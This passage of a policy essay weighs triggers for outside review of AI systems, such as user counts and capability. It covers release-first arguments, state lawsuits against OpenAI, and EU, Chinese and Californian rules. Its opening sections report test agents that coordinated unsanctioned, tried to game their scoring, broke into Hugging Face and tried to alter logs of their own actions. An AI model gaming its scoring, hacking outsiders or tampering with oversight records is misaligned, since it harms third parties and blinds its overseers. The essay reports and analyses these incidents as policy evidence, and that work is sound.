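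Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it reported no evidence of tampering with its public models. The damage seems to have been modest, but it affected a company that had no part in the test.

A rule based on user numbers would not have helped prevent this. OpenAI has said it never intended to release the prototype, which did much of the hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol did become a public product, so such a rule might eventually have led to a review, but the reviewer would have examined it with its safeguards on.

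OpenAI was also slow to notice. Forlini (2026) gives the timeline in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruders had affected OpenAI's data. It did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20.

OpenAI then gave access to outside investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately but found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined the attack, though no malicious user had asked them to attack anyone. Many of the agents on the message board had mistakenly been given impossible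 tasks. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it.

The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and focused on one week of activity. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and METR warns that these agents were often unreliable. The exact counts may therefore change, but OpenAI confirms that the break-in happened and that its own models were involved.

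Other tests have gone wrong too. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Schwab and colleagues cite nineteen unsanctioned actions that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded in ten of its own test runs. Testing for dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous, so a rule that requires more testing will create more chances for such accidents.

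The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that a model with no users can harm outsiders, but weaker evidence for the existing thresholds. The EU Act excludes models used for research or prototyping before they go on the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, and a prototype that a company never plans to sell seems to fit that exception. California does cover internal use, and large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from it, normally every three months. Most of the incidents they must report involve death, injury or a catastrophe, but one category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with records of their own actions, so lawyers could dispute whether that category applies.

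To prevent the break-in, a review would have had to take place before testing began. A reviewer could then have asked how OpenAI isolated the agents, who was watching them, and what would make someone stop the test. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. A review just before release would be too late, even if it were triggered by capability.

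### Harm from models below the threshold

A rule based on capability has a weakness too, because people can become attached to a chatbot that isn't clever. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that involved no training computation and mostly turned users' statements back into questions. He was disturbed by how readily people confided in it.

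Flattery doesn't take much ability. An assistant can agree with everything a user says, including that he should stop taking his medication, even if it can't hack anything. A weak model may even give bad health advice more often, because it is less accurate about medicine.

California's definition of catastrophic risk shows how a capability law can miss these harms entirely. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Suppose a companion app seriously harms 500 of its 50 million users, ten times the law's figure. The definition would not cover these harms, because they happen in 500 separate conversations, none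 of which involves a weapon, a crime or an escape.

Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of California's law with the EU Act that found a similar gap in reporting. Neither law has a way to add up related incidents that are too small to count on their own.

Supporters of the capability approach can fairly answer that they never meant it to cover everything. Anderljung and colleagues wanted frontier rules to be one part of a wider set of policies and called for urgent action on the risks of existing systems. But the other policies need a trigger too, and the number of users is a natural choice for harms that build up one conversation at a time.

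### Four cases

In the table below, "strong" means that a model has abilities dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, and "weak" means that it doesn't.

| Model and audience | Example | User-number trigger | Capability trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, few users | A student's homework helper with 1,000 users | Misses it | Misses it |
| Weak model, many users | A companion app with 50 million users | Catches it | Misses it |
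| Strong model, few users | OpenAI's hacking prototype | Misses it | Catches it, if the rule covers internal use |
| Strong model, many users | A leading assistant built on a frontier model | Catches it | Catches it |

The table assumes that a capability trigger measures capability correctly. A computation threshold would miss a strong model trained unusually efficiently and include a weak model trained inefficiently. The toxic-molecule system would set off neither trigger, since it had few users and a narrow purpose.

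Even when a system meets both triggers, a company could do well on one review and badly on the other, because the reviewers would look at different things. A reviewer worried about capability would want to know whether the model can hack into a bank and whether its safeguards hold up against someone determined to get past them, while a reviewer worried about scale would ask how the assistant responds to a frightened 14-year-old.

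### Combining the triggers

Lawmakers could require review only when a system is both highly capable and widely used, or when it meets either condition. The first rule covers only the last row of the table and would have missed the Hugging Face prototype. The second covers every row except the first.

The EU comes closest to combining capability and reach. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to a model's high-impact capabilities and have a significant effect on the European market, because of either the model's reach or actual or foreseeable harm to things like public health and safety (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026, *Global AI Governance Overview*). Reach can help bring a model under the stricter rules, but a popular companion app on a weak model would probably stay outside them because its risks don't come from high-impact capabilities.

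American states are moving towards an either-or arrangement through separate laws. ZwillGen (2025) describes some states considering bills on frontier models, and others working on companion chatbots and mental health treatment. The second kind of bill, however, regulates a use regardless of how many people the product reaches. A true either-or rule would add a threshold for audience size. The company behind a leading assistant would then face one review before testing a powerful new model internally, and another before releasing the finished product to tens of millions of people.

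## The case for releasing first and correcting in use

A review before release is worth requiring only if it can find the problems that matter. People who favor releasing products first and correcting them in use doubt that it can. They argue that most serious faults depend on who uses a product and for what, which nobody knows in advance.

### Gradual release as a safety method

The best-known statement of this view is OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The company wanted to release a series of increasingly powerful systems and learn from each one, so that it would never have only "one shot to get it right". It argued that this would let people and governments get used to AI and write rules for it while the stakes were relatively low. It also thought planning without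 experience from earlier releases was very hard, because most expert predictions had been wrong so far.

OpenAI at first held back GPT-2, a text generator far weaker than today's assistants, because it feared malicious uses. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company then expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, and practised for that by treating early systems with outsized caution. It now expects steady progress and thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. On this view, it wrote, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

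The argument depends on steady progress. If each model is slightly more capable than the last, a mistake with the new one will probably do about as much harm as earlier mistakes did, and the old lessons will mostly still apply. After a big jump in ability, a company can't count on either. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that the balance between the benefits and dangers of release could shift, and said that in that case it would significantly change its plans.

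Gradual release is also compatible with outside review. In the same 2023 document, OpenAI said it was important that companies like itself "submit to independent audits before releasing new systems". It added that outsiders might at some point need to review a system before training starts. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to withhold models with highly dangerous abilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. So OpenAI already reviews its most capable models before release, and the dispute is over whether an outsider must check its work.

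*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes two relevant events. On September 28, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, then its newest model, because of safety concerns. The next day, the *New York Times* reported that employees had warned of lax supervision of model tests, and that executives had dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases. An outside reviewer would have added little to the decision to withhold Astra, but might have supported the employees who raised the warnings.

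A company can learn a lot from use without a mass release. With 300,000 users, it would probably see at least one case of a fault that seriously harms 1 user in 100,000. Among 300 million users, the same fault would harm about 3,000 people, and the company would learn little more from most of those cases than from the first few. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* points out that learning from released products suits OpenAI's commercial strategy. That doesn't refute the argument for releasing first, but learning about safety would often justify only a much smaller first release than a company would choose for sales.

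### When only use reveals the harm

Some effects appear only when a system is in mass use. A trial with 300,000 users can't show whether AI will replace a country's accountants or how it will affect the country's schools.

Economists disagree about whether a society still learning about a technology's risks should adopt it slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) modelled such a society in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* and found that it should adopt the technology gradually. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, replied in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that the conclusion depends on how society learns. In the earlier model, people can discover harms without anyone using the technology, which Gans calls lab learning. He thinks this is unlikely for harms such as misinformation, disrupted education and lost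 jobs. If only use can reveal these harms, society learns nothing about them by waiting, and faster adoption brings both the benefits and the knowledge of harms sooner.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a product has a 70% chance of being good for society, worth 10 points a year, and a 30% chance of being bad, doing 30 points of harm a year. Its average value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 points a year, so a society that had to make one permanent decision would reject it. But suppose the product would last two years, and one year of use is enough to find out which kind it is. Society would then use it in the second year only if it is good, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 points on average. Over both years, releasing the product is worth −2 + 7 = 5 points on average.

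| How society learns | Release now | Wait a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only from use, and it can withdraw the product | −2 + 7 = 5 | 0 | Release |
| Only from use, and release is permanent | −2 − 2 = −4 | 0 | Don't release |
| From tests during the wait | 5 at most | 0 + 7 = 7 | Wait |

In the first row, release is worthwhile even though the product does more harm than good on average in its first year, because the lesson is worth more than the loss. In the second row, the lesson is useless because nobody can act on it. Gans reaches a similar conclusion about irreversible harm, according to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's short summary of his paper. When a release is permanent, reliable laboratory tests become much more valuable. Without them, the decision depends on how worried people are.

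Staged release does better still if a small release reveals as much as a large one. If a tenth of the public gets the product in the first year, the average loss that year shrinks to 0.2 points and the two-year total rises to 6.8. Even if those users could never give the product up, the total would be 5.9, because a bad product would go on harming only a tenth of the public. But Gans is concerned with harms that may not show up until nearly everyone uses the technology, and a small release could miss them.

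AI releases fall on both sides of Gans's distinction. A developer can change an assistant that runs on its own computers within hours, but it can't take back a model that people have downloaded or undo a death. His argument is therefore strongest for products that the developer runs itself and whose likely harms are mild enough to repair or compensate for.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that expands a technology it can never scale back, where learning can come from both use and waiting. The firm knows at least as much about the dangers as the regulator does, but it cares too little about the harm or gains too much from success. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the firm will learn or what it wants, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy whose worst-case result is best.

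They prove that a speed limit achieves this. The regulator caps how far the technology may expand in each period and sets the next cap based on new evidence. The firm may go slower, and when it does, it usually wants to keep the option of stopping, which also benefits everyone else. This is close to staged release with a check before each step. But the model assumes that the regulator can work out the right cap and that every expansion is permanent. The second assumption exaggerates the danger of a product the developer can switch off.

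### What approval costs

The classic evidence on the harm done by waiting comes from medicine. A 1962 American law required drug companies to prove that a new drug worked before they could sell it. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman compared the years before and after the law and found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had fallen by more than half, with little sign that the law had kept out many ineffective ones. He concluded that patients had lost more than they gained.

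A comparison like this can't fully separate the law's effects from those of other changes. For example, chemists may have already found the easier drugs. The result also depends on how often stricter rules prevent a disaster like thalidomide, and a decade of data isn't enough to determine that.

How much proof a product needs before release depends on what people have without it. Let *p* be the probability that the product helps, *B* the benefit if it does, and *H* the harm if it doesn't. Release is worthwhile on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, or when *p* is greater than *H*/(*B* + *H*). For a drug against a fatal disease, *B* might be 9 and *H* only 1, so anything more than a 10% chance of success would be enough. For a drug against a mild rash, *B* might be 1 and *H* 9, so the maker should be more than 90% sure.

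A general assistant's users include people who live a day's journey from the nearest doctor, who may gain a lot from imperfect medical advice, and people with a good doctor nearby, who gain little. A reviewer could set different standards for different features or groups of users, but a single yes or no for the whole product applies to everyone alike.

Software reviewers would have the same lopsided incentives as drug regulators. If a reviewer approves a harmful product, its victims can complain. The people a delayed product would have helped usually never find out, so a reviewer gets less blame for being too cautious.

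The delay should be much shorter for software, because reviewers don't have to wait for patients to get better or worse. Most users will also have the previous version in the meantime, so they lose only the improvement.

Suppose the improvement is worth $1 a week to each of 50 million users. Delaying it four weeks for a review would cost them $200 million. If preventing a serious injury is worth $1 million, the review breaks even by preventing 200 of them, or one for every 250,000 users. That seems achievable for a new product. It looks much harder for monthly updates, because twelve such reviews a year would have to prevent 2,400 injuries.

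### Small companies, incumbents and foreign rivals

A review's fixed costs hurt small companies most. A hypothetical $2 million review would cost 4 cents per user for a product with 50 million users and $2,000 per user for one with 1,000. The proposal avoids most of this problem by exempting small products, but it doesn't help a company with ten employees and hardly any revenue whose free app suddenly becomes popular. Lawmakers could tie the fee to revenue so that such a company would pay little.

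Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that requiring licences to build or distribute powerful AI would reduce competition. More products would then depend on the same few models, so a single flaw could expose all of them, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Supporters of outside review also point to shared flaws, but as a reason to check the dominant products.

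A user threshold would at least affect the incumbents first, because they already have mass-market products. A challenger would need a review only once it had tens of millions of users, but by then it would be starting to threaten the incumbents, and a slow reviewer could protect them. A deadline for the reviewer would reduce this risk. The rule would also have to cover products already on the market. Otherwise, ChatGPT would keep its billion users without a review while its next rival waited for one.

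*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), a response to Acemoglu and Lensman on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argued that rival nations with "less aligned" values strengthen the case for moving fast. The reply is that a review before mass release restricts what a company offers the public, while its researchers can keep developing better models. A foreign company that wanted tens of millions of users in the same country would need a review too.

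Delaying a release for outside review could slow research somewhat, because it postpones revenue and user feedback. No reviewer can hold back a foreign model that people download and run on their own computers.

### Resilience in place of permission

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into what they call resilience, the capacity of a society to deal with harm. They draw on Marchant and Stevens, who sorted the ways of governing a new technology into four. Risk analysis and precaution come before release, while liability and resilience deal with harm afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with them that the first two suit AI poorly, because the risks are hard to establish before people use a system. Liability does better, but the cause of a harm is often difficult to prove, and the fear of lawsuits may discourage useful products.

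Most resilience work has to happen before the harm does. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which helps whether a would-be attacker learned from a chatbot or a textbook. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point to the early internet, where worms did billions of dollars of damage. Software companies responded by improving their browsers and operating systems, releasing fixes faster and paying people to report flaws, and governments didn't restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful and that government help with security could plausibly have reduced the damage.

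These examples involve attackers, and the argument is less developed for a companion app that leaves lonely teenagers worse off. Resilience in that case might mean crisis lines, and doctors and teachers who know to ask about chatbots. A country can't put these in place in the few months an app takes to become popular.

Kapoor and Narayanan object mainly to measures they call extraordinary. Such measures restrict people because of harm that hasn't happened yet, burden companies that aren't directly responsible for it, or bypass normal law-making. A compulsory review before mass release is clearly a restriction based on harm that hasn't happened yet. The objection about responsibility applies less well, since a company whose assistant gives a child dangerous advice is more responsible for the result than one whose tool a criminal misuses. The review wouldn't bypass normal law-making if a legislature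 passed the requirement.

They also regard voluntary evaluations before release as a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare, and they list auditing among the measures both sides of the debate accept. They would presumably object much more to a reviewer's veto than to a published review. One of their own examples supports more testing. New York City released an "evidently inadequately tested" chatbot that told businesses to break the law.

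Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to transform society and its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will set the pace of change. They write that resilience is the most neglected defence and "must become central". They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but oppose protecting the status quo for its own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. They also ask whether drug testing could become faster and more efficient, a question that also applies to reviews of AI.

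The main weakness of the argument is that much of this resilience doesn't exist yet. Kapoor and Narayanan partly blame the US government, which would have to pass laws, allocate money and coordinate many agencies. Private money has started to arrive. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to societal resilience. But *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warned in December that operators of critical infrastructure in the US are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

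OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* compares resilience to the systems societies built around cars, such as seatbelts. The comparison also shows a drawback of releasing first, since carmakers sold cars for decades before seatbelts became standard.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, takes a position in between. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she observes that an ability that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop only a couple of years later. She calls such intervals adaptation buffers and would use them to build defences. A review before release could lengthen the buffer a little, and defenders could use its findings to decide what to prepare for.

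### Correcting a product in use

A company that releases first has to notice problems quickly. Monitoring software can scan conversations and agents' actions for warning signs, such as a user who mentions suicide or an agent that tries to use a stolen password. It will miss anything that happens offline, but incident reports can catch some of that. If doctors, users and companies all report to one central body, that body may notice a pattern in ten similar cases from ten hospitals that each saw only one.

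Once the company knows about a fault, it can roll the product back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o in 2025. This works only if the company has kept the earlier version running and that version doesn't have the same fault. If both versions have the fault, the company has to repair it, and until then must restrict the product or leave people exposed. A recall is a stronger step, in which the company withdraws the product, sometimes on a regulator's orders. A car recall requires millions of owners to visit a garage, but the developer of an online assistant can switch it off for everyone at once. Somebody outside the company still needs the power to order a recall when the company refuses.

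Lawsuits give companies a reason to do all of this without being ordered to. How strong that reason is depends on how often victims win. If a product does $100 million of harm and victims recover a tenth of it, the company expects to pay $10 million, and lawsuits alone give it no reason to spend $20 million on prevention. A start-up with few assets has even less to lose.

### California and Florida go to court

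Two American states are now testing how much courts can do. On November 16, 2026, four months after the Hugging Face break-in, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over it. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he accuses the company of ignoring warning signs, monitoring its experiments poorly and misleading the public about safety. The suit relies on a law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about interference with rights that a community shares. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

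The case has already shown that legal action can usefully bring information into the open. Bonta alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If he is right, anyone who relied on the company's public reports would have missed about two-thirds of the incidents.

The financial threat is hard to estimate, partly because it depends on how the court counts violations. California wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, the amount 2,000 subscribers to OpenAI's $200 plan pay in a month. If it counted each of a million misled users, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants restitution and any profits from the practices it objects to.

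Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". This claim conflicts with the view that companies can learn about dangers only from experience. Proving it would show that a competent outsider could have warned OpenAI before the test began.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June. The ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The complaint cites the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine after long conversations with ChatGPT, and the alleged use of ChatGPT by the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University. The state's attorney general also wants to hold Altman personally liable.

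To win damages for harms like these, a state or a family generally has to show that the product helped cause them, and the defence can point to other possible causes in the person's life. The case has also moved slowly. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge returned it to the state courts in September. The two sides had therefore spent part of the first three months arguing over which court should hear it, and ChatGPT remained in use throughout.

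On September 28, Florida asked for faster action. The state's attorney general thinks OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026). He wants the court to stop the company from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

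Florida asks in its lawsuit for outside checks that start during development, earlier than Marcus proposed. A judge who agreed would have to decide who counts as a third party, which safeguards are good enough and when OpenAI may proceed. Judges have little technical staff for this work and would probably have to appoint an expert to review the company's models.

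## Laws that already use the number of users

Since 2023, the European Union has put extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, so there is some evidence of how a user threshold works in practice. Legislators wrote the law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), with social networks, online shops and search engines in mind, but it now covers ChatGPT too. The EU's AI Act and laws in China and California also use the number of users for some purposes.

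### The 45 million threshold

The threshold of 45 million users was about 10% of the EU's population when legislators chose it. Under Article 33 of the DSA, as published by the Council of the EU, the European Commission must adjust the threshold if the population changes by 5% or more. Every platform and search engine publishes its own user count, averaged over the past six months. Once a service passes 45 million, the Commission must designate it before the extra duties can apply. They take effect four months after the Commission notifies the company.

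The Commission can designate a service even if the company refuses to publish a user count, because it may rely on any other information it has. A designation ends only after the service has spent a full year below the threshold of 45 million users. Stripchat, an adult webcam site, lost its designation in May 2025, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

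A designated service must assess the risks it creates at least once a year and take reasonable measures to reduce them. These risks include illegal content, damage to elections, harm to children and harm to users' physical and mental well-being. The service must also pay for an independent audit and contribute a fee towards the cost of its supervision. This fee rises with the number of users but can't exceed 0.05% of the company's worldwide net income, so a company that made a loss the year before pays nothing. That would protect a start-up whose free app suddenly becomes popular, though it would still have to pay the auditor. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

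### How long it took to cover ChatGPT

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "Very Large Online Search Engine" under the Digital Services Act on August 31, 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first generative AI service to be designated under the Act, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The designation was based on 159.1 million users, counting only people who used ChatGPT to search the web.

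| Six months ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The first two figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* and the last from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Each is a six-month average of a fast-growing number, so the monthly count was higher than the average by the end of each period. The average of 41.3 million covers six months centred on New Year 2025, and the average of 120.4 million covers six months centred on the start of July. If growth between those points was smooth, ChatGPT search passed 45 million users by about February 2025.

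ChatGPT search probably crossed the threshold in February 2025, but OpenAI did not publish a figure above it until October. The Commission took another ten months to designate the service, and OpenAI then had four months to prepare. The service's first compulsory risk assessment is due by January 2027, nearly two years after it probably crossed the threshold. By September 2026, its EU audience was already about four times the threshold.

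ChatGPT's 120 million monthly users were well above the DSA's threshold of 45 million, but the Commission took ten months to designate it because the DSA applies to platforms and search engines, and ChatGPT wasn't obviously either. In October 2025, Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* still called its inclusion hypothetical. The Commission later aimed to finish in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that it was still assessing the question in late April. It then decided that ChatGPT was a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can search the web, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest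 digital safety rules* (2026).

By that reasoning, the rules would probably not cover a companion app with 50 million European users if it neither searched the web nor let users publish anything, even though such an app is one of the strongest cases for a user threshold. A law written for AI could avoid this by counting the users of any AI system, whatever the system does.

It is also unsettled how much of ChatGPT the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that search users are only part of its European audience. The law also requires a company to assess risks from "related systems", and they think the ordinary chat function may qualify. Even if it doesn't, they expect the assessment to cover how the model's design affects the information people get. A long conversation with a suicidal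 teenager that never involves a web search would be harder to include in the assessment.

### Assessing a feature before launch

Article 34 of the DSA comes closest to what supporters of outside review want. It requires designated services to assess their risks every year and before launching any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. In April 2024 the Commission used this rule against TikTok.

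TikTok had launched an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The Commission worried that this would be addictive, especially for children, and asked for the risk assessment that TikTok should have done before the launch. TikTok missed the deadline. On April 22 the Commission opened a formal case and threatened to suspend the rewards programme, and two days later TikTok suspended it voluntarily. In August TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently.

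TikTok Lite was new and available in only two countries, so a threshold based on its own users would have missed it. The duty applied because TikTok already had far more than 45 million users. The case also moved quickly for a regulatory action, probably because it is easy to prove that a document is missing. It takes much longer to show that a company's document is inadequate. The Commission designated Temu, an online shop, in May 2024 and, almost exactly two years later, fined it €200 million for failing to assess the risks of illegal products, according to PPC Land.

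The Commission is now investigating an AI feature under the same rule. X, the social network, built the AI assistant Grok into its service, and people used it to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. X restricted the feature in January 2026. On January 26 the Commission opened an investigation into, among other things, whether X had assessed the risks of Grok's functions before adding them. By the end of August, PPC Land had reported fines and preliminary findings in several other cases, but for Grok only that an investigation had been opened.

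Grok came under the DSA because it was built into X, which the act covered. According to Agence Europe, the Commission had already indicated that large AI models could fall under the act if a company built them into a designated service. If the same images had come from a separate Grok app, it would have been unclear whether that app counted as a platform.

In both cases the Commission stepped in after people were already using the feature. Article 34 requires a company to assess an important new feature before launch, but not to show anyone outside the company the assessment by then. The company also decides, at least at first, whether a feature is important enough to need one. A modest amendment would make companies send the assessment to the regulator a few weeks before launch. They could also list the planned features they consider minor, so that the regulator could ask about any that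 looked more serious.

OpenAI brought its dots agents to the EU a few weeks before the new duties begin. If it launches something similar there next spring, it will have to decide whether that launch needs its own assessment.

The UK's Online Safety Act imposes a similar duty on services of any size that host users' content. They must reassess the risk of illegal content before making any significant change to their design or operation. Some further duties do depend on the number of users, but the threshold varies with the design of the service. A service that recommends content to its users falls into the top category if it has more than 34 million UK users, or more than 7 million if users can also share content onward. An AI law could likewise set a lower threshold for a companion chatbot that remembers users' personal details than for a translation tool.

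### Who checks the risk assessment

Article 37 requires an independent audit at least once a year, at the company's expense. The company must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions. The company sends its risk assessment to the Commission when the assessment is finished, but may wait to publish the results until three months after it receives the audit report. If OpenAI completes its first assessment in January 2027 and the audit takes most of a year, the public may not see the results until early 2028.

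*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) studied the first 19 audits, which companies published in late 2024. The accounting firm EY carried out nine, and Deloitte and KPMG another seven. The auditors found material inaccuracies in the public disclosures of nearly every company, which suggests that even a paid auditor is better than none. But most relied heavily on the companies' own documents and procedures, with little sign of independent testing.

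X's auditor, FTI Consulting, concluded that X was giving researchers the access to public data that the law requires. The Commission had provisionally found the opposite, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million for this and other breaches. Zornetta concentrates on disclosure rules, so her study offers less evidence of how well auditors judge risk assessments. Those are probably harder to audit, because an auditor can check a published number against a database, but no database lists the harms a company failed to foresee.

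Once the new duties apply to OpenAI, outside researchers approved by a national regulator will also be able to do some checking by requesting internal data about risks, as Vermeulen and Lemoine explain. This process has been slow so far. Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and researchers had withdrawn six of them, according to PPC Land.

### Business customers under the AI Act

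Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act lists the criteria the Commission can use to put a model under the stricter rules even if it is below the computation threshold. Most concern the model itself, such as its size, training data and test results, but two concern its users. The act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission may also consider the number of registered end users, for which the annex gives no figure.

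Having 10,000 business users puts a model in the stricter class only if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from the act's scientific panel. The provider then has to evaluate the model, reduce the most serious risks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need permission to keep selling the model. After six months, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider.

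The Commission doesn't appear to have designated any model this way. It has had little need to, because the leading models exceed the computation threshold. Annex XIII would be more useful for a model that took little computation to train but became very popular. Ten thousand businesses is a low threshold for a successful supplier, considering that OpenAI claims more than two million worldwide. But the provider of a popular, weak model could argue that its risks fall outside the act's definition of systemic risk.

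Unlike the DSA, which counts consumers, the annex counts business customers, which makes sense for a model. Schwab and colleagues note that every system built on a model inherits its abilities, and that nobody can see all of them from a single application. If 10,000 companies rent the same model, a flaw in it could appear in customer service, hiring and medical advice at once, even if none of those companies has a large audience.

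The AI Act also treats research differently from the proposal for outside review. The text on AGORA, a database of AI laws, exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The exemption depends on purpose, so a company selling a tool couldn't claim it just because it had only a thousand customers, while a researcher running a very large experiment might qualify.

### Assessments in China

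China requires more before release than the EU does. Under its 2023 rules on generative AI, a company must complete a security assessment if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials interpret this broadly enough to cover general chatbots open to the public. The company assesses the service itself or pays someone else to do it, then registers the service with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, whose officials examine the application. A service that fails can't lawfully open to the public, and if the company launches it anyway, the authorities can order corrections or suspend it.

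The assessment is based on older rules, from 2018, which require a company to assess a new service before launch, and again if a large increase in users significantly changes the service's power to influence opinion. The rules don't define how large the increase must be. The company has 30 working days after the increase to submit the new report, so the service can keep growing in the meantime.

China's December 2025 draft rules on human-like companion services were more exact. A company would have to assess a service at launch and again when it reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment would cover users' ages, how long they spend on the service and how the company responds to someone in crisis, and the report would go to the provincial internet regulator. App stores would have to check that a service had completed its assessment before listing it.

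China has 1.4 billion people, so its draft threshold of 100,000 monthly users is about 1,400 times lower than the EU's as a share of population. With a check at launch as well, the regulator wouldn't need to predict which services will become popular. But a start-up would have to complete an assessment before it had any users, which is a burden that supporters of a user threshold want to spare small products.

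The Chinese system is also weak evidence on whether review makes people safer. Its reviewers look closely at political content, and a service that responds badly to a child's questions about self-harm may still pass if it avoids forbidden subjects. The system does show that a government can require review before release and still have a large AI industry.

### California's million-user rule

California's SB 942 applies to any company that makes a generative AI system with more than 1 million monthly visitors or users. The company must offer a free tool for detecting images, video and audio that its system made, and must mark that content so people can identify it. SB 942 doesn't require a risk assessment or approval of the system. Complying is fairly cheap, so a low threshold and a rough count of users do little harm. A mistaken count would do much more harm if it triggered a two-month review.

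| Law | What triggers the duty | What the company must do | Who checks before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly EU users, then designation | Assess risks yearly and before critical new features | Nobody |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | A Commission decision, partly based on user numbers | Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | No one has to approve it |
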